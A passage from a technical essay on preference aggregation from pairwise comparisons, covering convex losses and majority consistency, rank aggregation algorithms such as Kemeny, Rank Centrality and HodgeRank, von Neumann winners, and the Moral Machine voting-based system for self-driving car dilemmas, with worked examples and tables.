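For differentiable losses, the same steps also rule out a tie between b and c. Since a log-concave F gives a convex loss, the argument is a second proof that maximum likelihood violates PMC. The argument also applies to hinge loss, but hinge loss ties b with c in this example, so it fails only the strict form of PMC.

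"Low-noise" is a misleading name for the condition when each judgment is a plain comparison. If every pair has the same number of comparisons and all answers agree with one ranking, there is no noise, but the condition fails because all net preferences are equal and it requires one to be at least as large as the sum of two others. Equal-sized samples from a Bradley–Terry model don't meet it on average either. If a beats b 60% of the time and b beats c 60% of the time, the condition requires a to beat c at least 70% of the time, but the model predicts 69.2%. The condition makes more sense when weights measure strength of preference. For instance, if w_xy is the number of stars by which a user rated x above y, the weights add up exactly along a path.

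If every pair is compared equally often and has a strict majority, the low-noise condition guarantees that the maximum likelihood estimate follows the majority order. Whenever the majority prefers x to y, x then has more wins and fewer losses than y against every third alternative, and these are the premises of Noothigattu and colleagues' Pareto theorem. The counterexample depends on unequal counts, since a and c were compared 74 times and b and c only once. On balanced data, PMC violations such as those in the previous section occur only where the low-noise condition fails.

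### Aggregating before fitting

The 2010 paper offers a convex loss that does succeed on low-noise populations. It penalises each wrong gap in proportion to its size, rewards each right one in the same way, and adds a term that keeps the scores from growing without limit:

Σ w_xy (β_y − β_x) + ν Σ r(β_x)

Here r is strictly convex and grows faster than any linear function, and ν is positive. With r(β) = β²/2, minimizing the loss gives each alternative a score of (wins − losses)/ν, so the method ranks by wins minus losses, the rule that satisfied every axiom except PMC in the previous section. Duchi and colleagues prove that, when the majorities contain no cycle, the loss is consistent exactly when this order agrees with every majority. In the 100 comparisons, wins minus losses are 51 for a, −24 for b and −27 for c, so the method gives the right order, though b is only 3 ahead of c.

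The 2013 paper goes further by combining the judgments before applying the loss. It first averages them to obtain w, then keeps only the net preference for each pair:

Σ max(w_xy − w_yx, 0) · φ(β_x − β_y)

If φ is convex and non-increasing with a negative slope at zero, this loss is consistent whenever the majorities contain no cycle. This is because every remaining term is lower when the scores follow the majority order, so widening all the gaps in that order brings each term as close as possible to its minimum. Scores that reverse a majority leave at least one term clearly above its minimum.

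The table below compares the methods. "Additive" means that the loss is a sum over individual judgments, apart from any penalty on the size of the scores.

| Loss | Convex | Additive | Follows the majority order on low-noise data | Follows every majority order without cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (Bradley–Terry) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Linear with a penalty (wins minus losses) | yes | yes | yes | no |
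| Convex loss on net preferences | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Pairwise 0–1 (Kemeny) | no | yes | yes | yes |

Convexity alone doesn't prevent a method from following the majority. The usual losses can fail to do so because they sum a convex penalty over conflicting judgments. When 60 people prefer x to y and 40 prefer y to x, cross-entropy applies a penalty for both groups, and the balance between them depends on the gap in scores. The aggregated loss cancels 40 votes on each side and applies a penalty only for the remaining 20.

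After this cancellation, the aggregated loss with cross-entropy as φ has no minimum at finite scores when the majorities form a ranking, because widening the gaps between scores always lowers it. With hinge loss, any scores in the majority order with gaps of at least 1 are equally good, whether the majorities were 51% or 99%. The scores no longer predict how often x will beat y, though such predictions are one of the main reasons to fit a random utility model.

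Aggregation also needs several judgments about the same query, and many queries are rare. Duchi and colleagues therefore take groups of k judgments about a query, aggregate each group, apply the surrogate to the result and average over all possible groups. A larger k brings each group closer to the population's preferences but makes the estimate less stable. They prove that the procedure converges if k grows slowly enough with the size of the dataset and the loss and scoring functions meet certain conditions.

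A developer can also aggregate comparisons into a relevance score for each item, for example with Borda counts or averaged log-odds, and then minimize a loss that is consistent for those scores. Duchi and colleagues leave the statistician to judge whether the scores reflect the population's preferences. Consistency then means agreement with the chosen aggregation rule, which need not follow majorities.

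They tested this second approach on data from Microsoft's Bing search engine, with 10,000 queries, about 100 results per query and 136 features per result. They generated comparisons from a Bradley–Terry model in which each result's utility was its recorded relevance score. Each method learned a linear function of the features, using between 200,000 and 1.6 million comparisons. One method minimised cross-entropy on individual comparisons. Another averaged the log-odds within groups of k comparisons and used least squares to fit targets derived from these averages. A third used least squares with the scores that unlimited data would produce. They ran each experiment 50 times and measured the loss under NDCG.

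Cross-entropy did better than the aggregated method for small k, but the aggregated method overtook it as k grew, and its advantage increased with the number of comparisons. At very large k, the improvement levelled off and the results became more variable. The aggregated method also beat the method with access to the limiting scores, which the researchers attribute to sampling artefacts and the restriction to linear functions.

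The experiment supports using aggregation for web search but provides little evidence about majority orders. Because the comparisons came from a Bradley–Terry model, cross-entropy would have recovered the correct order from enough data if each result could have had its own score. It did worse than the least-squares method when scores had to be a linear function of the features and performance was measured by NDCG, which the least-squares method was designed to optimise.

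### Convex likelihoods and intransitive preferences

When majorities form a cycle, a model that can represent the cycle may be preferable to one that forces the alternatives into a ranking. Such a model can give each alternative several numbers. If football teams have separate numbers for attack, defence and endurance, for example, team a can tend to beat b, b to beat c, and c to beat a. In *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, Makhijani and Ugander (2018) asked whether any model of this kind keeps the concave log-likelihood that makes Bradley–Terry easy to fit.

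Let λ_x be the list of numbers representing alternative x, and let f(λ_x, λ_y) be the probability that x beats y, with f(λ_x, λ_y) + f(λ_y, λ_x) = 1. If f is log-concave, it provably can't produce a cycle in which each alternative beats the next with probability above one half.

Their proof averages the parameters in several steps, but averaging all three pairs at once is shorter. Suppose f(λ_a, λ_b), f(λ_b, λ_c) and f(λ_c, λ_a) are all above one half. Each alternative appears once in the first position and once in the second, so the average of the three pairs is (m, m), where m is the average of λ_a, λ_b and λ_c. By log-concavity, f(m, m) is at least the geometric mean of the three probabilities, so it is also above one half. This is a contradiction, because an alternative with parameters m must beat an identical one exactly half the time.

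The theorem concerns models that compute every probability from numbers attached to the alternatives. A model with a separate parameter for each pair can represent any cycle and still has a concave log-likelihood. However, its parameter count grows with the square of the number of alternatives, and it can't predict the result for a pair nobody has compared. The quadratic growth matches Ramaswamy and Agarwal's bound for convex surrogates.

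Makhijani and Ugander accept a non-concave likelihood instead. Their model gives each alternative three numbers, and x beats y if at least two of x's numbers are higher than y's after random noise is added. The model can represent arbitrarily long cycles and approximate any set of win probabilities among three alternatives arbitrarily closely. Fitting may get stuck at a local maximum, so they ran each fit five times. The local maxima they found had nearly the same likelihood, so the lack of a guarantee of finding the global maximum did little visible harm in these tests.

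The more common majority cycles are, the more a convex model loses by excluding them. Makhijani and Ugander examined seven elections. In three of them, no three candidates formed a majority cycle, and the highest count in any of the seven was 18 out of 286 triples. In a set of ratings of 100 jokes, 90 of 161,700 triples were cyclic. The video game *Super Street Fighter IV* had the most, with 476 of 6,545 triples of characters, or about 7%. Excluding cycles therefore does little harm for most of these datasets, but a convex loss can still reverse a majority when there is no cycle.

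## Rank aggregation algorithms in machine learning

Some machine learning algorithms rank alternatives without minimising a loss over individual comparisons. They either search for a ranking directly or compute scores from the table of win rates by counting, by simulating a random walk or by least squares. Most are proven to recover the right ranking when the comparisons follow a particular model. Otherwise, they can produce different rankings of as few as three alternatives.

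The win rates in Noothigattu and colleagues' Example 5.2 make a convenient test, this time with equal weight on all pairs. a beats b 60% of the time, a beats c 60% of the time, and b beats c 10 times out of 11, so the majority order is a, b, c.

### Combining the results of search engines

In *Rank aggregation methods for the Web* (2001), Dwork, Kumar and colleagues looked for a way to merge the result lists of several search engines. There were then at least 24 general-purpose engines, and web page creators were manipulating the engines to push their own pages up the lists. A handful of engines ranked hundreds of pages, whereas an election usually has many voters and few candidates. No engine ranked all the pages.

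Dwork and colleagues took Kemeny's rule as their ideal and proved that computing it is NP-hard even for four lists. One of their substitutes uses the footrule distance between two lists, which is the total number of places that items move from one list to the other. If the lists are complete, a matching algorithm finds the ranking with the smallest total footrule distance in polynomial time. That ranking has at most twice as many pairwise disagreements with the lists as the Kemeny ranking does.

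They also looked for a computationally efficient way to keep one property of Kemeny's rule, the extended Condorcet criterion. Suppose the alternatives split into two groups, and for every x in the first group and y in the second, a majority prefers x to y. The criterion requires the whole first group to rank above the second. If the majority preferences form a ranking, we can split it after any position, so the criterion determines the entire order. Strict PMC is therefore a special case of the criterion.

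Dwork and colleagues wanted the criterion as a defence against spam, by which they mean pages that an engine ranks higher than human evaluators would. If fewer than half of the engines rank a spam page too high, most engines still rank every good page above it, and the criterion puts it at the bottom. If most engines rank it too high, no way of combining their lists will help. The Borda count doesn't offer this protection, because a very high position on one list can outweigh low positions on several others.

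Their procedure, local Kemenization, repairs a ranking produced by any other method:

1. Take the alternatives in the order of the initial ranking, and add each one to the bottom of a new list.
2. Move it up one place at a time for as long as a majority prefers it to the alternative directly above.

In the test case, Borda's order is b, a, c. The procedure places b first, moves a above b because 60% prefer a to b, and leaves c at the bottom. This gives the majority order a, b, c.

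The result always satisfies the criterion. Suppose some member of the second group ended up above a member of the first. Then somewhere in the ranking, a member of the second group would be directly above a member of the first. But a majority prefers the lower of these two, so the procedure would have swapped them.

Local Kemenization need not produce a Kemeny ranking when the majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose a beats b 60% of the time, b beats c 70% of the time, and c beats a 80% of the time. Local Kemenization leaves the order a, b, c unchanged because both pairs of neighbours agree with the majority, even though the order places a above c, against an 80% majority. The Kemeny ranking is b, c, a, which contradicts only the 60% majority for a over b.

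Exact Kemeny rankings are easier to compute than the hardness proof suggests. Ali and Meila compared 104 algorithms and combinations of them for the problem. They found that real instances fall into three regimes (strong, weak and no consensus) and recommend different algorithms for each.

### Random walks

Dwork and colleagues proposed four random walks, MC1 to MC4, for producing the initial ranking. Each walk moves repeatedly from one page to another, favouring pages that the lists rank higher, and a page's score is the long-run share of time the walk spends there. Beating a strong page raises a page's score more than beating a weak one, because the walk visits strong pages more often and so has more chances to move from them to the page that beat them.

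MC3 picks a random list and a random page on it, and moves to that page if the list ranks it above the current one. With complete lists and a random starting point, a single step of this walk reproduces the Borda order. MC4 picks a random page and moves to it if a majority of the lists rank it above the current page, which generalises Copeland's rule. The orders these walks produce may violate the extended Condorcet criterion, so they may still need local Kemenization.

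*Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) defines a similar walk for pairwise comparisons. Let A_xy be the share of comparisons between x and y that y won, and let d be the largest number of opponents any alternative has. From x, the walk moves to each opponent y with probability A_xy/d and otherwise stays at x. The algorithm outputs the stationary distribution π, the long-run share of time the walk spends at each alternative.

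Under the Bradley–Terry model with unlimited data, A_xy = e^(β_y) / (e^(β_x) + e^(β_y)), and therefore

e^(β_x) · A_xy = e^(β_y) · A_yx

If the walk spends time at each alternative in proportion to e^β, it moves from x to y as often as from y to x. This distribution is therefore stationary, and it gives the correct utilities.

Rank Centrality divides by the same d for every alternative, whereas the version of MC3 for pairwise data divides by x's own number of opponents. The same calculation then gives x a weight of e^(β_x) times its number of opponents, which inflates the scores of alternatives that have faced many others. In simulations with 400 alternatives and randomly selected pairs, Negahban and colleagues found that the errors of MC1 to MC4 and win counting persisted however many times each selected pair was compared. Rank Centrality's error shrank as quickly as maximum likelihood's.

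They also proved that, when the pairs are random, slightly more than n log n comparisons are enough for n alternatives. If the number of comparisons is of a lower order than n log n, some alternatives will probably have no link to the rest, so no method could do much better. Rank Centrality needs more data if the comparison graph consists of clusters with few links between them, because the walk then moves slowly between clusters.

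Whatever the data, the stationary distribution satisfies

π_x · Σ_y A_xy = Σ_y π_y · A_yx

Rank Centrality is the fair bets method from the tournament literature, applied to win rates. When every pair is compared the same number of times, it therefore responds properly to added wins, but reversing every result doesn't always reverse its ranking.

*Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, 2013) described Rank Centrality as a method-of-moments estimator for the Bradley–Terry model. Such an estimator takes equations that hold on average under a model and chooses the parameters that make them hold exactly in the data. Maximum likelihood uses the equations for total wins, and Rank Centrality uses the equations above. Both recover the utilities if the model is true, but they give different estimates if it isn't.

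With three alternatives and equally many comparisons per pair, Rank Centrality orders the alternatives by the product of their two win rates, whereas Bradley–Terry and Borda order them by the sum. In the test case, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for a and 0.4 × 10/11 ≈ 0.364 for b, so Rank Centrality places b narrowly first.

### Least squares

HodgeRank, the method that Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, introduced, starts from a number Y_xy for each pair that says how strongly the data favour x over y. It then finds the scores whose differences come closest to these numbers, by minimising

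Σ n_xy (β_x − β_y − Y_xy)²

where n_xy is the number of comparisons between x and y. This only requires solving a system of linear equations.

One choice for Y_xy is x's win rate minus y's. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses this version to rank language models. This choice gives the Borda order if every pair has equal weight, and Jiang and colleagues present the method as a generalisation of Borda to incomplete data. Another choice is the logarithm of the odds that x beats y. Under Bradley–Terry this equals β_x − β_y, so with unlimited data the scores match the true utilities.

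Jiang and colleagues wanted a "certificate of reliability" as well as a ranking. The part of the comparison data that the scores do not explain is a flow around cycles, and its size is meant to indicate how far to trust the ranking. They divide this flow into cycles among three alternatives and cycles that appear only in longer loops. If most of the inconsistency is of the first kind, the ranking may be right on a coarse scale but wrong among alternatives ranked close together. In their example, people might not agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them might prefer the second group to the first.

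The cyclic part can be large even when the majorities contain no cycle, because it measures whether strengths of preference add up along the ranking. In the test case with win-rate differences, which has no majority cycle, it accounts for 30% of the total sum of squares. Even if everyone agreed on one ranking of three alternatives, the cyclic part would be 11%, because each Y_xy would equal 1, while the gap between first and third would have to be 2 to equal the sum of the other two. Jiang and colleagues conclude that data with a large cyclic part may have no reasonable global ranking, but this doesn't follow for someone who cares only about majorities.

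### Which algorithms recover the majority order

Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014), in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, asked when each algorithm converges to an optimal ranking, meaning one with the least pairwise disagreement, which is the majority order if there is one. Let p_xy be the probability that x beats y, with p_xx = 1/2. They use three conditions, each more general than the one before:

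- Bradley–Terry: the probabilities p_xy follow a Bradley–Terry model for some set of utilities.
- Low-noise: whenever p_xy > 1/2, Σ_z p_xz > Σ_z p_yz.
- Generalised low-noise: there are weights α_z such that, whenever p_xy > 1/2, Σ_z α_z p_xz > Σ_z α_z p_yz.

Their own algorithm uses a support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for separating two classes of points. For each pair, it subtracts one alternative's list of win rates from the other's and labels the result according to which alternative the majority prefers. The SVM then looks for weights α that give every pair the correct sign by as wide a margin as possible. An alternative's score is the sum of its win rates weighted by α.

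The table applies the algorithms to the test case. The scores follow from the definitions, with equal weight for each pair, and don't come from any of the papers. The last column gives the most general condition that guarantees the majority order.

| Method | Scores of a, b and c | Order | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win counting (matrix Borda) | 1.20, 1.31, 0.49 | b, a, c | Low-noise |
| Bradley–Terry maximum likelihood | 0, 0.16, −1.04 | b, a, c | Low-noise |
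| Rank Centrality | 0.429, 0.432, 0.140 | b, a, c | Bradley–Terry |
| Least squares on log-odds | 0.27, 0.63, −0.90 | b, a, c | Bradley–Terry |
| SVM | 2.14, 1.14, 0.14 | a, b, c | Generalised low-noise |
| Kemeny | – | a, b, c | Majorities form a ranking |

The low-noise condition says that the Borda order agrees with every majority, so counting unsurprisingly works under it. Rajkumar and Agarwal found it more surprising that maximum likelihood does too, but Bradley–Terry and Borda always give the same order when the weights are equal. Equal weights are essential, because the 100 comparisons derived from Duchi and colleagues' proof in the previous section satisfy the low-noise condition, yet Bradley–Terry fitted to the raw counts still puts c above b.

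Duchi and colleagues' low-noise condition, described in the previous section, differs from Rajkumar and Agarwal's. When all pairs have equally many comparisons, Duchi and colleagues' condition implies Rajkumar and Agarwal's, but the converse does not hold. Bradley–Terry models always satisfy Rajkumar and Agarwal's condition but generally fail Duchi and colleagues'.

Rank Centrality and least squares on log-odds can get the majority order wrong on low-noise populations. Suppose a beats b 95% of the time, a beats c 80% of the time, and b beats c 60% of the time. The win rates add up to 1.75 for a, 0.65 for b and 0.60 for c, so counting gives the majority order. Rank Centrality puts c second, because the product of c's win rates is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and b's is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. Least squares on log-odds also puts c second. Both methods penalise b heavily for losing almost every time to a, while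 counting treats the difference between 20% and 5% like any other 15-point difference.

The generalised condition holds for nearly every population whose majorities form a ranking. Almost every table of win probabilities is an invertible matrix, and with an invertible matrix, weights can be chosen to produce any scores, including scores in the majority order. The weights may have to be large, though, and large weights magnify sampling errors in the win rates.

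In the test case, the SVM's weights on the win rates against a, b and c are about 1.34, 3.96 and −1.52, so a higher win rate against c lowers an alternative's score. The score gap between a and b equals the gap between b and c, although one majority is 60% and the other 91%. The scores no longer reflect strength of preference, as with Duchi and colleagues' loss on net preferences.

### How good is counting?

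Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, defended the simplest method in the table. They call it the Copeland method, but it counts individual wins rather than majority contests won, so it would usually be called a form of Borda. They assume nothing about the win probabilities, but they do assume that the number of comparisons for each pair is drawn from the same distribution, so the data are roughly balanced.

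Their main theorem concerns finding the top k of n alternatives. Let τ_x be the probability that x beats an alternative chosen at random, and let Δ be the gap in τ between the alternatives in positions k and k + 1. Each pair has r chances of a comparison, each of which happens with probability p. If

Δ ≥ 8 √(log n / (npr))

then counting wins finds the right set with a probability of at least 1 − 1/n¹⁴. If the factor 8 is replaced by 1/7, then no method can be reliable for all populations that meet the bound, even if the comparisons are known to follow a Bradley–Terry model. Apart from that constant factor, knowing the model is therefore no help in this task.

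Shah and Wainwright need no low-noise condition because they define the correct ranking as the order of the τ values, which is the Borda order by definition. Rajkumar and Agarwal instead define it as the order with the fewest disagreements. In the test case, counting converges to b, a, c at the best possible rate, but a statistician who regards the majority order as correct would consider that ranking wrong.

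The two targets coincide under strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if x ranks above y, x beats every z at least as often as y does. All random utility models have this property. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) cites experiments in which people's choices contradicted the parametric models but usually satisfied this weaker condition. It also explains why one number per alternative may not be enough. If buyers always choose the more economical car when fuel use differs greatly, and otherwise choose by comfort, the win rates can satisfy strong stochastic transitivity without fitting any F.

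The test case fails the property because a ranks above b but beats c less often than b does. The earlier 60–40 pool of two groups with different utilities also fails it. Such cases satisfy only weak stochastic transitivity, which requires just that the majorities form a ranking. Shah and colleagues equate this with Rajkumar and Agarwal's low-noise condition, but the test case satisfies weak stochastic transitivity and not the low-noise condition.

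### When the majorities form a cycle

In 2015, Rajkumar and three co-authors studied populations whose majority preferences contain cycles. No ranking can respect every majority in such a population, but one may still want good alternatives at the top. They showed that existing algorithms can fail to put a Condorcet winner first, and they proposed others that provably do. If there is no Condorcet winner, some of the new algorithms put the top cycle first, which is the smallest group whose members all beat every alternative outside it. The extended Condorcet criterion requires the same, so local Kemenization also achieves this once there is enough data to get each majority right.

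Neither approach determines which alternative to choose within the top cycle. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) suggest choosing at random according to a von Neumann winner. This is a lottery over the alternatives such that, for every alternative y, a draw from the lottery beats y with probability at least one half, where drawing y itself counts as half a win. Social choice theorists had already studied such lotteries under the name maximal lotteries.

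Take the cycle in which a beats b 60% of the time, b beats c 70% of the time, and c beats a 80% of the time. The von Neumann winner picks a with probability 1/3, b with probability 1/2 and c with probability 1/6. Against a, it wins with probability

1/3 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.5

and the results against b and c are the same. A von Neumann winner always exists. One can picture a game in which two players each name an alternative and the one whose alternative wins a comparison gets a point. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a random strategy that does at least as well as a tie on average, whatever the opponent names. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery picks it every time.

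In a three-way cycle, each alternative's probability is proportional to the majority margin between the other two. If c's win rate over a rises from 80% to 90%, b's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.57 and c's falls from 0.17 to 0.14. Extra wins for c therefore lower its probability relative to b's, which would violate Noothigattu and colleagues' monotonicity if that condition were applied to these probabilities.

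Dudík and colleagues needed the concept for systems that learn while in use. In each round, the system receives a context, such as a search query, chooses two actions and observes which wins. The alternatives are policies, rules that choose an action for each context, and it is often unrealistic to expect one policy to beat all the others. According to the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), one of the three algorithms by Dudík and colleagues finds the lottery by running two copies of a standard learning algorithm against each other. The other two are meant for large sets of policies, for which the first is too slow.

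### Raters who differ

Zhang and Chen (2025) return to Kemeny's objective in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*. They propose an estimator called MASTER for raters who each rank a few alternatives. It is the same as Kemeny's rule when each rater compares only two. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so their algorithm looks for an approximate solution. It finds a starting order by maximising a smoothed version of the objective, then tries all rearrangements of three adjacent alternatives at a time until none improves the order.

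They tested it on simulated data with about two comparisons per pair. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each method put in the wrong order when there were 100 alternatives.

| How the comparisons arise | Counting | Bradley–Terry | MASTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority strength varies at random between raters and pairs | 8.9 | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| Majorities are weaker between the top and bottom halves than within them | 12.5 | 8.7 | 1.7 |
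| Bradley–Terry model | 7.1 | 3.8 | 6.5 |

In the last case, MASTER makes about 70% more errors than Bradley–Terry, though Zhang and Chen call it only slightly inferior. Reducing each pair to a net count of wins discards information about strength that is useful when the model is right.

Zhang and Chen also ranked 875 tennis players by their professional matches from 2000 to 2018. Only 7% of the pairs had ever met, and who meets whom depends on how good the players are, which is why counting put David Ferrer ahead of Andy Murray. Bradley–Terry ranked Andy Roddick fifth and Lleyton Hewitt eleventh, and MASTER swapped them. Zhang and Chen trace Roddick's high position to his five wins in nine matches against Novak Djokovic, whom both methods rank first; Hewitt won only one of seven. But Roddick and Hewitt each won seven of their matches against each other, and Hewitt had the better record against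 Andre Agassi and Juan Martín del Potro, the players ranked just below fifth place. With no true ranking to check against, one can reasonably prefer either order.

Zhang and Chen's proof that MASTER finds the right order assumes that, for every pair, all raters are more likely to favour the same alternative, though the probability may vary between raters. This is plausible for judges of quality who vary in skill. It excludes people who want opposite things, such as the two groups with opposite utilities in the first section's example. For them, MASTER will still return the ranking it can find that contradicts the fewest answers, but the theorem no longer guarantees that a correct ranking exists.

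## Moral Machine: learning each voter's preferences and then voting

Most of the methods so far pool everyone's comparisons into one dataset, which causes trouble when people want opposite things. Virtual democracy instead fits a separate model to each person and lets the models vote on each new case. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017; presented at AAAI 2018) builds such a system for self-driving cars.

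Noothigattu and colleagues used data from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors dilemmas in which a car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. Visitors see 13 dilemmas per session and pick the outcome they prefer in each. The dataset contains 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters, or about 14 each. They intend the system only for cases where no technical measure can still prevent the harm and no legal rule determines what the car should do.

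### Four steps

1. Collect comparisons. Each alternative is a list of 23 numbers, which describe whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 character types (such as pregnant woman, male athlete or dog), and how many there are in total.
2. Fit a Thurstone–Mosteller model to each voter. Voter i has a list of weights β_i, one per feature, and her utility for an alternative x is the weighted sum of its features, β_i · x.
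3. Average the weights of all voters to get a single list, β̄.
4. When a dilemma arises, choose the alternative with the highest β̄ · x.

In the second step, the chance that voter i prefers x to z is Φ(β_i · (x − z)), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. Φ is log-concave, so the fit is easy enough to compute for a million people. Utility depends on features, so the model also covers dilemmas that nobody has seen. But linear utility is restrictive, because a fifth child must add as much utility as the first, and a child must have the same weight whether or not she is crossing legally.

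β̄ · x is the average of all the voters' fitted utilities for x, so the system picks the alternative with the highest average utility. The third step exists for speed, since a car can't consult a million models in a split second. Ideally, the single model would reproduce the mean profile, which is the distribution of rankings one gets by picking a voter at random and then drawing a ranking from her model. Noothigattu and colleagues found no straightforward way to compute the best weights for this, so they matched utilities instead. They prove that β̄ is the best choice by that standard.

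### Why the choice of voting rule stops mattering

The averaged model gives a probability for every ranking of the available alternatives. One can treat these probabilities as vote shares and hold an election, but then one has to choose a voting rule, and in the 21 ballots of the first section Borda and Copeland chose different winners. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that with the averaged model the choice hardly matters, as long as the rule meets three conditions:

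- Anonymity: it doesn't matter who cast which vote.
- Neutrality: the rule treats all alternatives alike.
- Monotonicity: if a is a winner and some voters move a up in their rankings, a still wins and no losing alternative becomes a winner.

Borda, Copeland and plurality, which counts only first places, all qualify. The proof uses swap-dominance. Alternative a swap-dominates b if every ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b swapped. For example, suppose the utilities of a, b and c are ln 3, ln 2 and 0 in the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to full rankings.

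| Ranking with a above b | Probability | Same ranking with a and b exchanged | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 33.3% | b, a, c | 25.0% |
| a, c, b | 16.7% | b, c, a | 8.3% |
| c, a, b | 10.0% | c, b, a | 6.7% |

The first half of the proof shows that an alternative with a higher mean utility always swap-dominates one with a lower mean. Let μ_a and μ_b be the mean utilities of a and b in the Thurstone–Mosteller model, and take any two values u > v. With the error variance that Noothigattu and colleagues use, it is

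e^(2(u − v)(μ_a − μ_b))

times as likely that a draws u and b draws v as the other way round. If μ_a is at least μ_b, this factor is at least 1. Summing over all the draws that produce a given ranking gives swap-dominance.

The second half shows that a rule meeting the three conditions can't elect b and reject a if a swap-dominates b. Suppose it did. Take each ranking with a above b that is more common than the same ranking with a and b exchanged. In the surplus votes, move b up to just below a. By monotonicity, b still wins and a still loses. Then move a down to b's old place, which can't help a, so a still loses. The surplus votes now have a and b exchanged, so the whole profile is the original with a and b swapped. By neutrality, a must now win, which is a contradiction.

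Every rule of this kind therefore elects the alternative with the highest mean utility, possibly in a tie. The theorem can't exclude ties, because a rule that elects every alternative also meets the three conditions.

### Stability

A car will face many different sets of alternatives, and its choices should be consistent across them. A voting rule is stable for a given model if, whenever some alternatives are removed and at least one winner remains, the new winners are exactly the old winners that remain. Borda and Copeland are not stable in general. Suppose half of the voters rank five alternatives x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Both rules elect x. If u and v are removed, both rules elect y, even though each voter still ranks x, y and w in the same order.

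With the averaged model this can't happen. When a's mean utility is higher than b's, a also gets strictly more Borda points and a strictly higher Copeland score. So the winners are exactly the alternatives with the highest mean utility, and removing other alternatives doesn't change which ones those are.

Swap-dominance alone doesn't make plurality stable. Noothigattu and colleagues give this profile:

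| Ranking | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | 35% |
| b, a, c | 35% |
| c, a, b | 10% |
| a, c, b | 10% |
| b, c, a | 10% |

Here a swap-dominates b and b swap-dominates c, but a and b tie under plurality with 45% of first places each. Without c, a wins by 55% to 45%, because the voters who rank c first prefer a to b. No Thurstone–Mosteller model produces such a profile, because a higher mean always brings strictly more first places in that model. Plurality is therefore stable there too.

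### Wider classes of rules

*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) replaced swap-dominance with two weaker relations. Under pairwise majority dominance, a dominates b if at least as many voters prefer a to b as prefer b to a. Under position dominance, a dominates b if, for every k, at least as many voters rank a in their top k as rank b there.

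The two relations can conflict. In one of their examples, 4 of 11 voters rank a, b, c; 2 rank b, a, c; 3 rank b, c, a; and 2 rank c, a, b. Alternative a beats each of the others by 6 votes to 5. But b has more first places than a, 5 to 4, and more places in the top two, 9 to 8, so every scoring rule that gives more points for a higher position elects b.

Fioravanti and colleagues show that if the majorities form a ranking, possibly with ties, then Kemeny's rule and seven others select exactly the alternatives that no majority rejects in favour of another. One of the seven is Nanson's rule, which repeatedly drops the alternatives with below-average Borda scores. It isn't monotonic, so the earlier theorem doesn't cover it. If position dominance ranks all the alternatives, every scoring rule with strictly decreasing points selects the top one. When the utilities are drawn independently from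 distributions that belong to the same common family, such as normal, Poisson or gamma, and differ in only one parameter, the majority relation and position dominance give the same order, so all these rules agree and are stable.

Fioravanti and colleagues conclude that agreement between the notions of dominance justifies the choice. This conclusion seems too strong. In an ordinary election, Borda and Copeland can choose different winners because voters have different preferences. The averaged model describes an electorate with a single set of utilities, whose members differ only by random error, so the two rules choose the same winner. The averaging is the contested step, and the theorems apply only after it.

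### What happens to the voters themselves

A small example, worked out from the definitions rather than taken from any of the papers, shows how much can change in that step. Suppose there is one feature, and a has one unit more of it than b. The weight on the feature is 1 for 60% of voters and −2 for the other 40%.

| | Weight | Chance of preferring a to b |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of voters | 1 | 84.1% |
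| 40% of voters | −2 | 2.3% |
| Mean of the voters' chances | – | 51.4% |
| Averaged model | −0.2 | 42.1% |

The mean weight is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2, so the system chooses b. But the mean chance of preferring a is 0.6 × 84.1% + 0.4 × 2.3% ≈ 51.4%, so a would win an election held on the mean profile. The theorem still holds, because it applies only when the electorate is the averaged model, in which 57.9% prefer b and every reasonable rule elects b.

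The two methods differ because probabilities can't exceed 1 but weights have no upper limit. If alternative a had only 0.2 units more of the feature than b, the mean probability of preferring a would be about 48.5% and both methods would choose b. As the difference between the alternatives grows, the smaller group's votes soon become nearly unanimous and can't count for much more, while its utilities keep growing.

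The model gives every voter's errors the same variance, so a large weight only means that a voter answers consistently. She may care deeply about the feature, or she may have read the dilemmas more carefully than others did. Averaging the weights gives her more influence in either case, so one can defend b on the ground that the 40% care more only if that is why they answer consistently.

This system satisfies two of the axioms from the earlier sections when they are applied to voters instead of comparisons. It satisfies a form of Pareto efficiency because if every voter's fitted utility is higher for a than for b, the average utility is too. It satisfies separability because if two groups of voters each put a above b, the combined group does too. Pairwise majority consistency fails even with two alternatives, as the case above shows, whereas a single model fitted to pooled comparisons satisfies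 it there. Monotonicity can also fail, as it can in other models that compute utilities from features.

### The tests

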